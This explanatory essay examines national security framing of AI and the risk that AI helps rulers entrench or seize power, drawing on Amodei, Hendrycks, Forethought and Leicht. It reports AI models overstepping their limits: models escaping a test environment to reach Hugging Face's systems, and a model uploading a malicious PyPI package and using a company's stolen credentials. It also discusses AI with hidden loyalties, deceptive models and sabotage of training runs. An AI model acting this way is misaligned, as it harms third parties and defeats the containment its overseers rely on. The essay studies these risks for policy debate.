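# National security framing of AI and the risk of concentrated state power

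## Why do advocates enlist security agencies?

National security framing of artificial intelligence (AI) presents AI risk mainly as a threat to the state, for defense and intelligence agencies to handle. In the United States, these security agencies include the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and defends sensitive government networks. Since about 2024, the framing has become more common among researchers, company heads and officials who expect AI to become capable of catastrophic harm.

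Many people who favor framing AI as a national security issue also worry about governments. They warn of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that many people and institutions used to share, and of entrenchment, in which rulers make themselves very hard to remove or overrule, by legal or illegal means. The executive, the branch of government that carries out the law, is an obvious candidate for both. In the United States, it includes the president and the agencies under the president, such as the Pentagon and the NSA.

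Advocates who ask the NSA to oversee AI while warning that an executive might abuse the technology hold two positions in tension, because the NSA is part of the executive. Whether the request undercuts the warning depends largely on why they want security agencies involved, and some of the reasons are good.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for treating an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside ordinary politics seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence, and an audience accepts or rejects the declaration. If the audience accepts it, the speaker wins support for emergency measures "beyond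 rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that the declaration is a speech act, which means that saying the words performs the act, as with a promise or a bet.

A real threat, such as a plague, can be framed as a security matter just as an invented one can. The framing changes which rules people are willing to give up. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) records the Copenhagen School's own unease about this, because talk of security tends to put the state at the center and can lead to escalating responses outside legal and political limits.

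*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies securitization theory to AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China. It argues that stories about existential risk from AI work as securitizing moves, which attract political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. The theory explains much less about how officials then use that authority, which the paper attributes to local institutional habit. In China, for instance, officials read threats as challenges to social stability and respond with comprehensive, state-centered rules. If the paper is right, the same words about AI could strengthen a closely supervised agency in one country and an unsupervised one in another.

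### The argument and its weakest step

Put as a list, the case for security agencies runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, can help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons.
2. Hostile states and terrorists will try to steal those models.
3. Security agencies hold secret knowledge about these threats, know how to protect sensitive facilities and can act fast.
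4. Nobody else can do these things well enough.
5. So security agencies should manage the risk.

The fourth step usually goes unspoken, and it carries a lot of the weight.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei gives an insider's version of the first step for biological weapons. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the written science behind dangerous pathogens is public, but the practical know-how is not. Amodei worries that a model can supply that know-how interactively, guiding an average person through a long procedure over weeks or months, much as a support technician talks a customer through a repair. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Other barriers are weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis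 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

The objection Amodei considers strongest is that people disturbed enough to want mass death may lack the patience for a project that takes months. He thinks this offers little protection, because one person with both the motive and the patience would be enough.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, point to the risk of cyberattacks on the old software that runs power grids and waterworks. Operators patch this software late or never, sometimes because the vendor has gone out of business. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. The three conclude that attackers have the advantage over defenders in critical infrastructure, as they do in biology.

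Amodei is more hopeful about cybersecurity, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defense might keep up with enough investment. The disagreement matters for policy because, if defenders can keep up, sharing knowledge of vulnerabilities among them looks better than keeping it inside an agency.

The cyber threat, at least, is already real. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes biological misuse among its categories.

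Later cases involved no human attacker. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to win a hacking exercise. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model opened an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran over about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get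 further into its infrastructure.

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test setups, but revised that judgment in September. Mythos 5 had discounted considerable evidence that its environment was real. In a rebuilt exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

These models ran without the safeguards of released products and had instructions to attack something. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what frontier models can do and how easily containment fails, but not of what any hostile government plans. They also fit badly with the fourth step, because Anthropic found the intrusions itself, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed them. To investigate further, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside both government and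 the AI developer that tests models or audits safety claims.

Theft, the second step, mostly concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ordinary ways for secrets to leave a lab, such as through an employee who believes the technology should be free or a researcher whom officials pressure during a visit home. They think it is implausible to shut out the most capable foreign intelligence services. At most US AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive away the talent the companies depend on. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, with the government helping to vet staff and sharing what it knows about adversaries' methods.

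*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the state to do more, starting with credible national commitments to defend AI systems against adversarial nations. It also calls for technical standards that auditors can verify, and a civilian body could write and check those standards.

The strongest reason to involve security agencies is their secret knowledge. Much of what governments know about weapons of mass destruction is secret by law, and a company that isn't allowed to see it cannot fully check whether its model would help someone build such a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that government has to take part in the testing, and AI companies say much the same. In March 2025 submissions to the White House's science office, quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Anthropic asked for federal agencies that could rapidly assess any powerful AI system, and OpenAI asked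 for classified threat intelligence.

Speed is a weaker reason to enlist security agencies, because acting quickly seems to depend more on the legal power to demand information than on an intelligence service. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the law require reports of AI incidents that occur after a model's public release, so that a government agency can monitor threats and counter them quickly. Its precedents are civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. In the United States, civilian regulators oversee the first two.

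Security agencies may also not understand AI well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), co-written by a guest scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, draws on dozens of discussions with national security leaders. It argues that AI will require deep changes to defense plans, comparable to those of the early nuclear age, and that the national security community is only beginning to grasp the implications. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to a licensing system partly because, they argue, most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new best practices in AI safeguards.

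All this supports giving security agencies certain jobs, such as testing models for weapons knowledge and warning companies about spies, much more than it supports putting them in charge.

### From Aschenbrenner to *Superintelligence Strategy*

Some advocates wanted security agencies in charge, or at least expected it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI smarter than people, before OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that brought the national security framing of AI to a wide audience. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) reproduces passages in which he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months and called superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project".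 In an interview the same month, quoted in Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), he argued that intelligence agencies would at the very least need to run security for the labs. Aschenbrenner expected the state to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

The deadline for the leak the essay predicted passed in June 2026, but the essay had followers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" to build such AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presented a year's study of how such a project might succeed or fail, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers.

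*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the fullest statement of the case for treating AI as a security problem, and it is partly a reply to these proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state races to build it, its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because that state could either lose control of the AI, which would harm everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Stopping the project is fairly easy. Rivals can spy on a lab's internal messages, hack a training run to quietly degrade it, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at a datacenter. Defense is slow and expensive by comparison. For example, building a datacenter deep underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Each state can therefore expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, which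 deters it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The obvious problem is the security dilemma, in which one state takes a defensive step, others cannot tell it is defensive, and all of them end up less safe. A datacenter that serves ordinary customers looks much like one that trains a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest clear understandings about which acts of sabotage would follow which provocations, building datacenters far from cities, and inspections that let rivals tell dangerous projects from harmless ones.

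This kind of deterrence is the first of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, targets terrorists, who are harder to predict and may not respond to threats. States would track advanced AI chips much as they do enriched uranium, help companies guard model weights, and push companies to check customers' identities and block requests for help with weapons. The third part, competitiveness, covers domestic chip factories, a secure supply of drones, easier immigration for AI scientists, and legal duties for AI agents.

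Most of the work this strategy would create for security agencies is abroad, watching rival projects and sabotaging them if necessary. At home, it recommends light legislation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, and rejects both nationalization and a single government project. Still, some of its tools could be used domestically. One is a chip that stops working unless the provider periodically reauthorizes it. It is meant to make smuggled hardware useless, but a government able to pressure the provider could also disable domestic users' chips. The paper's list of threats and responses covers six threats, from terrorism to the loss of control over automated AI research, but does not include a government using AI against its own citizens.

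### The same framing against regulation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the language of national security to argue for more oversight of AI, but many others have used it to argue for less. Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules that slow its developers because it has to outrun its rival. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Companies made a similar argument that March, in the same round of submissions in which they asked for federal testing and classified intelligence. OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri sees a related pattern in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative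 AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement, but concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial.

Abiri argues that deregulation does little for national security, without denying that AI threatens it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead that a country gains by deregulating may disappear within a year, while the dangers of careless development remain.

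Deregulation can easily come with a larger role for security agencies. In its submission, OpenAI also wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a patchwork of state laws. This matters to anyone worried about government power because it would move oversight from legislatures, which debate in public, to dealings between companies and federal agencies, some of which work in secret.

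Official vocabulary also changed in 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the language of AI safety is now used to advance national security aims, and that this weakens risk thresholds. This criticism goes further than Abiri's because it holds the security framing itself partly responsible for lower standards. Abiri accepts security as a goal but argues that deregulation fails to serve it.

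### Who holds both concerns

Advocates of enlisting security agencies contradict themselves only if they also fear concentrated state power, and not all of them do. Aschenbrenner favors enlisting the agencies but shows little of that fear. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the head of Microsoft could stage a coup by ordering engineers to hack the president's computer, Aschenbrenner replied that the government would not let them, according to the exchange quoted in Control Plane. He trusted American checks and balances to restrain the government itself, saying they "have held for over 200 years" (quoted by Dubach). His trust may be complacent, but it is consistent with his support for enlisting the agencies. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, at least in the passages Abiri quotes, also places the autocratic danger in Beijing.

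Others fear concentrated power and find the security case weak. Hendrycks and colleagues, in an unsympathetic account of a camp they disagree with, say it opposes export controls on AI chips because such controls would concentrate power and open the way to a one-world government. They say the camp also sees no real security threat in publishing model weights, because it believes that AI favors defense. People who think this way have no reason to invite the NSA in, so they don't have to reconcile its involvement with their fear of concentrated power.

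Hendrycks and colleagues also hold both concerns. They warn that AI surveillance might sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime". To counter concentrated wealth and authority, they suggest giving every citizen a personal key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease out. They discuss these ideas briefly but spend many pages on sabotage and smuggling.

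Amodei gives the second concern far more space. He had told Congress in July 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to US national security within two to three years. His essay, published on January 26, 2026, and covered the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), defends supplying AI to the defense and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies. He reasons that autocracies will arm themselves with AI and that democracies can only respond by matching and outclassing them. Anthropic was supplying these agencies when the essay came out, so this half of the position also suited the company. By April, however, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from government use by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, as Control Plane reports.

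The other half of Amodei's position was less convenient for his company. He thinks the use of AI to seize or hold power is probably substantially more worrying than its use by terrorists and lone attackers. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to abuse AI in this way. Democracies with strong AI industries come second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large datacenters and AI companies like his own. His essay compares a democracy's AI arsenal to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

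Amodei argues that a democracy should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance of its own citizens and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, since a democracy may need both to defend itself, and he wants them closely scrutinized, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. The main fear is that one person or a handful of people might be able to command an army of drones without needing anyone else to agree to carry out the orders.

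## How could AI help rulers entrench power?

Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Even dictators have to share some power with the people they depend on. Amodei fears that a drone army controlled by a handful of people could remove this check.

Refusal has mattered at some important moments. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel cites the East German border guards who did not shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. His other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov was not defying a tyrant, but a more obedient officer might have started a nuclear war.

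Refusal is also less dependable than these stories suggest. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research group Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk research. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without shooting each other. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, which becomes believable if nobody objects. A tenth of an army can beat a hostile majority this way, because soldiers in the majority don't know how many others also oppose the coup.

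The same logic protects the constitution in an established democracy. Soldiers expect other soldiers to obey the law, so hardly anyone tries a coup. Plotters who succeed still need a functioning country. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed power back after discontent spread through much of society.

AI threatens this check once it can replace people entirely, because a leader then no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A clerk who uses a good AI model works faster but can still refuse orders. Davidson calls full replacement a "phase shift" in a Future of Life Institute interview, which appears in full in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

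Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. All three depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when the paper came out. Cyber offense has advanced a good deal since then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

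### Loyalty to one leader

The first risk factor would arise only if machines could do the whole job of a soldier or an official, the government deployed them widely, and someone trained them to put a leader's orders above the law.

Military AI today simply follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If a military removed the operators but kept the same design, it would have an army that followed orders whether or not they were legal, even if no one had openly chosen to create one.

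The head of state is the obvious person to exploit military AI, because in many countries they formally command the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders.

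Davidson thinks a robot army loyal to the president would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids one, since its drafters never considered the possibility. A president could get such an army by publicly insisting that military AI should obey the commander in chief and winning that argument, a plan that doesn't take a brilliant AI strategist to think of.

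Replacing civil servants with loyal AI would remove another source of resistance to a ruler. Davidson's example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, which met pushback when it tried to fire federal workers. The state still needed somebody to do the work. If AI could do it, that objection would no longer apply, and the government could dismiss employees who might have refused an improper order. Forethought worries especially about electoral commissions and other bodies that exist to check the executive.

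### Hidden loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. To arrange this, someone who controls the system's training would have to give it a loyalty that goes undetected in every test, including tests by people who can examine its inner workings.

By 2025 researchers had built demonstration models that concealed their aims, but Forethought judged the deception basic and easy to discover. The danger would grow once AI did most AI research, because fewer humans would watch the training and disloyal models could help build the next disloyal generation.

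Company executives are the most likely to give AI systems hidden loyalties, because they control the training. A president has less reason to do so, since presidents can demand loyalty openly. Within a state, hidden loyalty would be more useful to people with no right to command the army, such as the head of a national AI project or a faction of officials. A foreign intelligence service or a government that exports AI might also try it. Davidson imagines the United States selling India systems that secretly serve American interests.

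Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of military robots could be enough for a coup if the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Standing aside helps whoever moves first, as it helped the plotters Singh describes, even though it looks like a cautious setting for a military robot.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access to AI could help a few people entrench power if their systems were much better than anyone else's at political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and nobody else could see what they were doing with them. This could happen even if the army and the ministries used no AI. If the opposition, the courts and the press had equally good systems, much of the advantage would cancel out.

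It is uncertain how large the advantage could be. Davidson cited two studies of persuasion from memory, including one in which University of Zurich researchers had an AI post on a Reddit debating forum. It ranked close to the top human commenters at changing people's minds. The forum's rules forbade AI posing as a person, and Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected that the study would never be published. Davidson was less sure about strategic planning. Code gives a model quick feedback because it runs or fails, whereas a political maneuver plays out slowly and its outcome has many causes.

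He also doubts that exclusive access to AI would by itself be enough for a coup, unless the AI were superintelligent and could design new weapons and build them in secret. A leader would more likely use the AI to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the government and the military.

Within the state, the president and a small circle of senior officials or officers with the right clearances are best placed to exploit the gap. Forethought expects that heads of state and military leaders may be able to demand access "on national security grounds", and that employees of an AI project would find it hard to stop them.

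### Coups and lawful entrenchment

In democracies, elected leaders more often weaken the checks on their power from inside the system than seize power illegally. They appoint loyal judges, fill the legislature with supporters and put pressure on the press, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, hardly any of them in mature democracies.

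Venezuela is Davidson's fullest example of backsliding. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. Backsliding becomes an executive coup once the last check on the executive is gone, though people may disagree for years about when that happened.

Entrenchment requires far less advanced technology than a coup by machine, which would need something close to robot soldiers. Davidson said in July 2025 that the AI systems of the time could already do a lot of surveillance and online content moderation. Entrenchment can also happen through the law. An AI that refused illegal orders would hinder a coup, but it would be much less useful against a leader who changed the law first or enforced existing law only against opponents.

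AI could make selective enforcement cheaper by reducing labor costs. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With AI to do the paperwork, a leader could audit, inspect and prosecute critics over rules that the state normally ignores.

AI could also weaken accountability by changing who pays tax. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the tax. Something similar already happens in countries whose governments rely on revenue from oil or minerals.

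### The price of watching every camera

Surveillance is the clearest example of a power that has been too expensive to use fully. No agency has enough staff to watch every camera feed. Dwarkesh estimates what it would cost to have AI watch them all.

He assumes that the United States has 100 million cameras and that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame comes to 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images. He uses a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which is enough to run a fairly good open model.

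A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera produces 3,153,600 frames, or about 3.15 billion tokens, which cost about $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which Dwarkesh rounds to $30 billion. He also assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. The table shows the cost under that assumption and under a much more cautious one, in which the price only halves each year.

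| Year | Price falls tenfold each year | Price halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 2027 | $3.2 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 2028 | $315 million | $7.9 billion |
| 2029 | $32 million | $3.9 billion |
| 2030 | $3.2 million | $2.0 billion |
| Five-year total | $35.0 billion | $61.1 billion |

If the price falls tenfold each year, nine-tenths of the five-year cost comes in the first year. A government that waited until 2027 would pay about $3.5 billion for the remaining four years combined. Checking every camera once a second would multiply each figure by ten, but waiting one more year would offset the increase. Even if the price only halved each year, a national government could easily afford the 2030 bill.

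The estimate of $3.2 million in 2030 covers only the cost of feeding images into a model, which would do the watching that used to require millions of attentive people. It leaves out the cost of getting the footage from the cameras' owners, storing it, generating the model's written output, and acting on the results. A surveillance state would therefore cost more than the estimate, and these other costs may fall much more slowly.

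Dwarkesh argues that much of this surveillance would already be legal because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect data that people share with third parties such as banks and phone companies. That claim is slightly too broad, because in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone-company records that track a customer's movements. But the government can still buy a great deal of personal data in bulk, and it hasn't made full use of that data mainly because it has too few people to read it.

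### How security measures narrow access

Exclusive access weakens the case for enlisting security agencies. It is sensible to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, hide the models' weaknesses from foreign spies and develop them in a few guarded places. But each of these measures also reduces the number of people who can use the best systems or know what others are doing with them.

Forethought agrees that developers should not release AI's strongest hacking and weapons capabilities to the public. But a rule that keeps out the public and most employees may not keep out a president. The restriction would then give the president the advantage over everyone kept out that a coup would need.

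Secrecy keeps people who might object from seeing how much more capable the rulers' AI is than their own. In a scenario by Hadshar, the US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Ordinary citizens get weaker models, while the council decides on military purchases and how income is distributed. By the time outsiders understand how much power the council has, they can do little about it.

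Forethought thinks that centralizing AI development in a single government project could give that project a lead of many years over everyone else. No other developer would then have systems good enough to check its work. The military would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every AI system the military used.

Despite these risks, centralizing AI development in one project could reduce the pressure to race, increase spending on safety and protect models better against theft. Forethought would accept centralization only if other risks made it necessary. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could even lower the risk of a coup compared with the situation in 2025, when AI companies and the executive faced few constraints. He would still prefer several regulated projects.

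The risk of a coup depends heavily on how many people can use a dangerous model and whether they answer to different institutions. The risk is highest when only one office has access, though this also makes the model hard for terrorists to get. Sharing access with independent auditors and legislators from every major party would greatly reduce the risk of a coup while slightly increasing the risk that terrorists get the model.

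Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a more important problem than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he says he has not compared the two in depth. He argues that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI anyway, whereas very few people want to kill everyone and almost everyone in power wants to stop them. If he is right, giving one office sole control of advanced AI to make it slightly harder to steal probably does more harm than good.

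### Control that secures itself

A ruler who gained exclusive access to AI might lose it, because technology tends to get cheaper and spread. In his mid-2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht explains why AI could be different.

Whoever controls AI chips and models can use them to keep that control, whereas owning a printing press did not help a king stop other people from printing. AI depends on advanced chips and large datacenters, which a government can find and control. The government can then use AI to monitor how others make and use chips, spot developers who are catching up, and speed up its own research so that they fall further behind.

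Leicht sees a similar loop in secrecy. Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, has the NSA decide which models count as a national security matter, and the plan is to classify those decisions. Once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to oversee AI, and outsiders who can't see the information can hardly prove them wrong.

He does not think anyone planned this. Officials react to one frightening incident after another, go too far and partly retreat, but they usually keep some of the new control. He also takes the security threats seriously and expects the state to increase its control whatever its critics say.

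The falling prices that make surveillance cheap are also a problem for this argument. If a given ability gets ten times cheaper every year, a model that once needed a guarded datacenter will soon run on hardware too common to police. Leicht accepts that this would happen if governments did nothing, but he expects them to step in first. He also notes that the leading open models are Chinese. The US government can discourage American companies from hosting those models, but it cannot stop Chinese developers from making them. A lockdown might therefore work only inside the United States, though that could be enough for a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office there.

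If powerful models spread, access to them would be less exclusive, but surveillance would get easier. Dwarkesh expects that if the leading companies refused to help a government, it could use an open model to analyze its camera feeds. He thinks AI makes everyone's existing resources more powerful, and the government already has the police and the army.

### Rival powers and unreliable machines

A serious objection to all of this is that other people will have power and good AI too. Davidson himself says that a government could not easily stage a coup by putting special loyalties into AI. A large group of officials would have to take part, and the companies supplying the models would notice the strange instructions and could go public. Hadshar adds that AI progress may never accelerate suddenly enough to leave competitors behind. More companies might reach the frontier, and cheap, capable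 models might make people more equal.

Filan asked why opponents would not use their own AI to stop a president. Davidson answered that a rival's AI can offer advice, but it cannot run on the army's robots or exercise the legal authority of a government office. AI companies are also less able to resist the government than they appear. Dwarkesh points out that the federal government issues permits for the power plants that datacenters need, enforces antitrust law and buys from the large firms that supply AI companies with chips and money. Elections may also come too late, since Davidson expects the danger to emerge and the outcome to be decided within a single four-year term.

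Rivals probably offer better protection against an open coup than against slow entrenchment. When tanks or robots surround a legislature, everyone sees at the same time that they need to resist. When a ruler entrenches power through many small legal changes, there is no such obvious moment to act together, and each rival can hope that another will object first.

Another objection is that a ruler would be foolish to rely on AI to keep power, because it might disobey. Davidson said in 2025 that AI systems still had "somewhat haphazard" personalities. An automated military would also contain hundreds of different systems, and a plotter would have to control enough of them without alerting the people who check for Chinese tampering.

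That protection fails if the ruler mistakenly trusts the AI systems. The coup could succeed, and the AI could later turn on the ruler who ordered it. A president surrounded by flatterers is unlikely to judge AI systems better than their developers do, and even developers make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, at first misjudged its own models after the intrusions of 2026.

Surveillance can help rulers keep power even when it makes many errors. A system that often flags the wrong person produces poor evidence for a court, but it can still frighten people into staying home from a protest.

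### What Davidson's 10% rests on

In a July 2025 interview, released as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. He put the risk at around 2% based on political trends alone, without AI. Asked about the next five years, he gave no figure but said he could not rule out a coup, because AI might soon automate AI research. Most of the difference between 2% and 10% comes from his expectation that AI will keep improving quickly while little restrains the companies or the executive.

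He repeated the 10% on AXRP the following month, this time without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought it likely that only a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that the government could take a lot of control over it if it tried. Someone would then have to decide to do something outrageous, and the technology would have to work. He gave each of these two steps about a 40% chance. Multiplying them gives 16%, though this calculation illustrates his guess more than it supports it. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or the executive could make the attempt.

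The fivefold increase comes from comparing two guesses by one researcher who studies this danger for a living, which is a reason to take the mechanism more seriously than the number. No better method is available yet. No country has had an AI-enabled coup or a fully automated army, so a rate can't be calculated from past cases.

The 10% estimate also measures something different from the risk of a state becoming too powerful. It includes coups by company executives, and Davidson did not say how much of the 10% they account for. It covers only the United States, although he thinks the risk is greater in China and Russia, where leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. It also excludes leaders who use AI to stay in office for decades without a coup, and that would take much less capable AI than a coup would.

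## Is it inconsistent to want oversight and fear the state?

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Many people who had long asked for government oversight of AI sided with the company. In March the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who used to favor "government control of AI" now opposed it.

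Critics have accused these advocates, often all at once, of holding contradictory beliefs, helping to cause the thing they fear, and losing the standing to object to it. Any one of these charges could be true without the others. A man who calls the police about a burglar and is then robbed by the officers hasn't contradicted himself, even though his call brought them to the house.

### The charge of contradiction

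Andreessen's remark is a single sentence, but the argument behind it seems to be this:

1. Advocates wanted government control of AI.
2. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic was government control of AI.
3. Advocates opposed the Pentagon's action.
4. Anyone who wants government control of AI and opposes a case of it holds contradictory beliefs.
5. So the advocates hold contradictory beliefs.

The argument fails because the phrase "government control of AI" is ambiguous. If it covers almost anything a government might do to an AI company, the fourth premise is false, because someone can want a few of those things without wanting all of them. If it means only the kind of oversight that advocates had requested, the second premise is false, because the Pentagon's actions were not oversight of that kind.

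Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours who has long called for oversight of frontier AI, offers a counterexample to the fourth premise. A city might let its fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and demanding bribes to let people pass, a resident who supported the power can object without hypocrisy. The written version, 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), adds that supporters of regulation constantly argue over which details would help and which would do harm.

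Their proposals differ a lot. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wants outside audits combined with legal liability, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She also wants regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter, because she expects companies to rush any test they must pass before a launch. None of these measures would let an official order a company to permit surveillance.

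In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei asks for more government power in some areas and less in others. He wants the government to be able to block a model if outside testing finds an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would get access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case, which would narrow the gap that makes exclusive access dangerous. A government could adopt all of these measures at once, so it is not inconsistent to want them all.

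David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, made a sharper version of Andreessen's complaint in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, quotes him as saying that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei had said that the effect of regulation depends on what it consists of. Sacks has a point, because some oversight centralizes power. But sending models to several competing private evaluators centralizes power much less than sending them all to the NSA, and Amodei's proposal allows private evaluators.

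Wiblin also distinguishes a good process from a good outcome. Someone can believe that cities should decide zoning and still dislike the current mayor's decision to block all new housing. This case is harder than the fire chief's bribes, because the mayor isn't breaking any rules. It raises the question of how bad an outcome must be to justify overriding the process, and Wiblin says only that reasonable people will disagree about particular cases.

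### The power stays on the books

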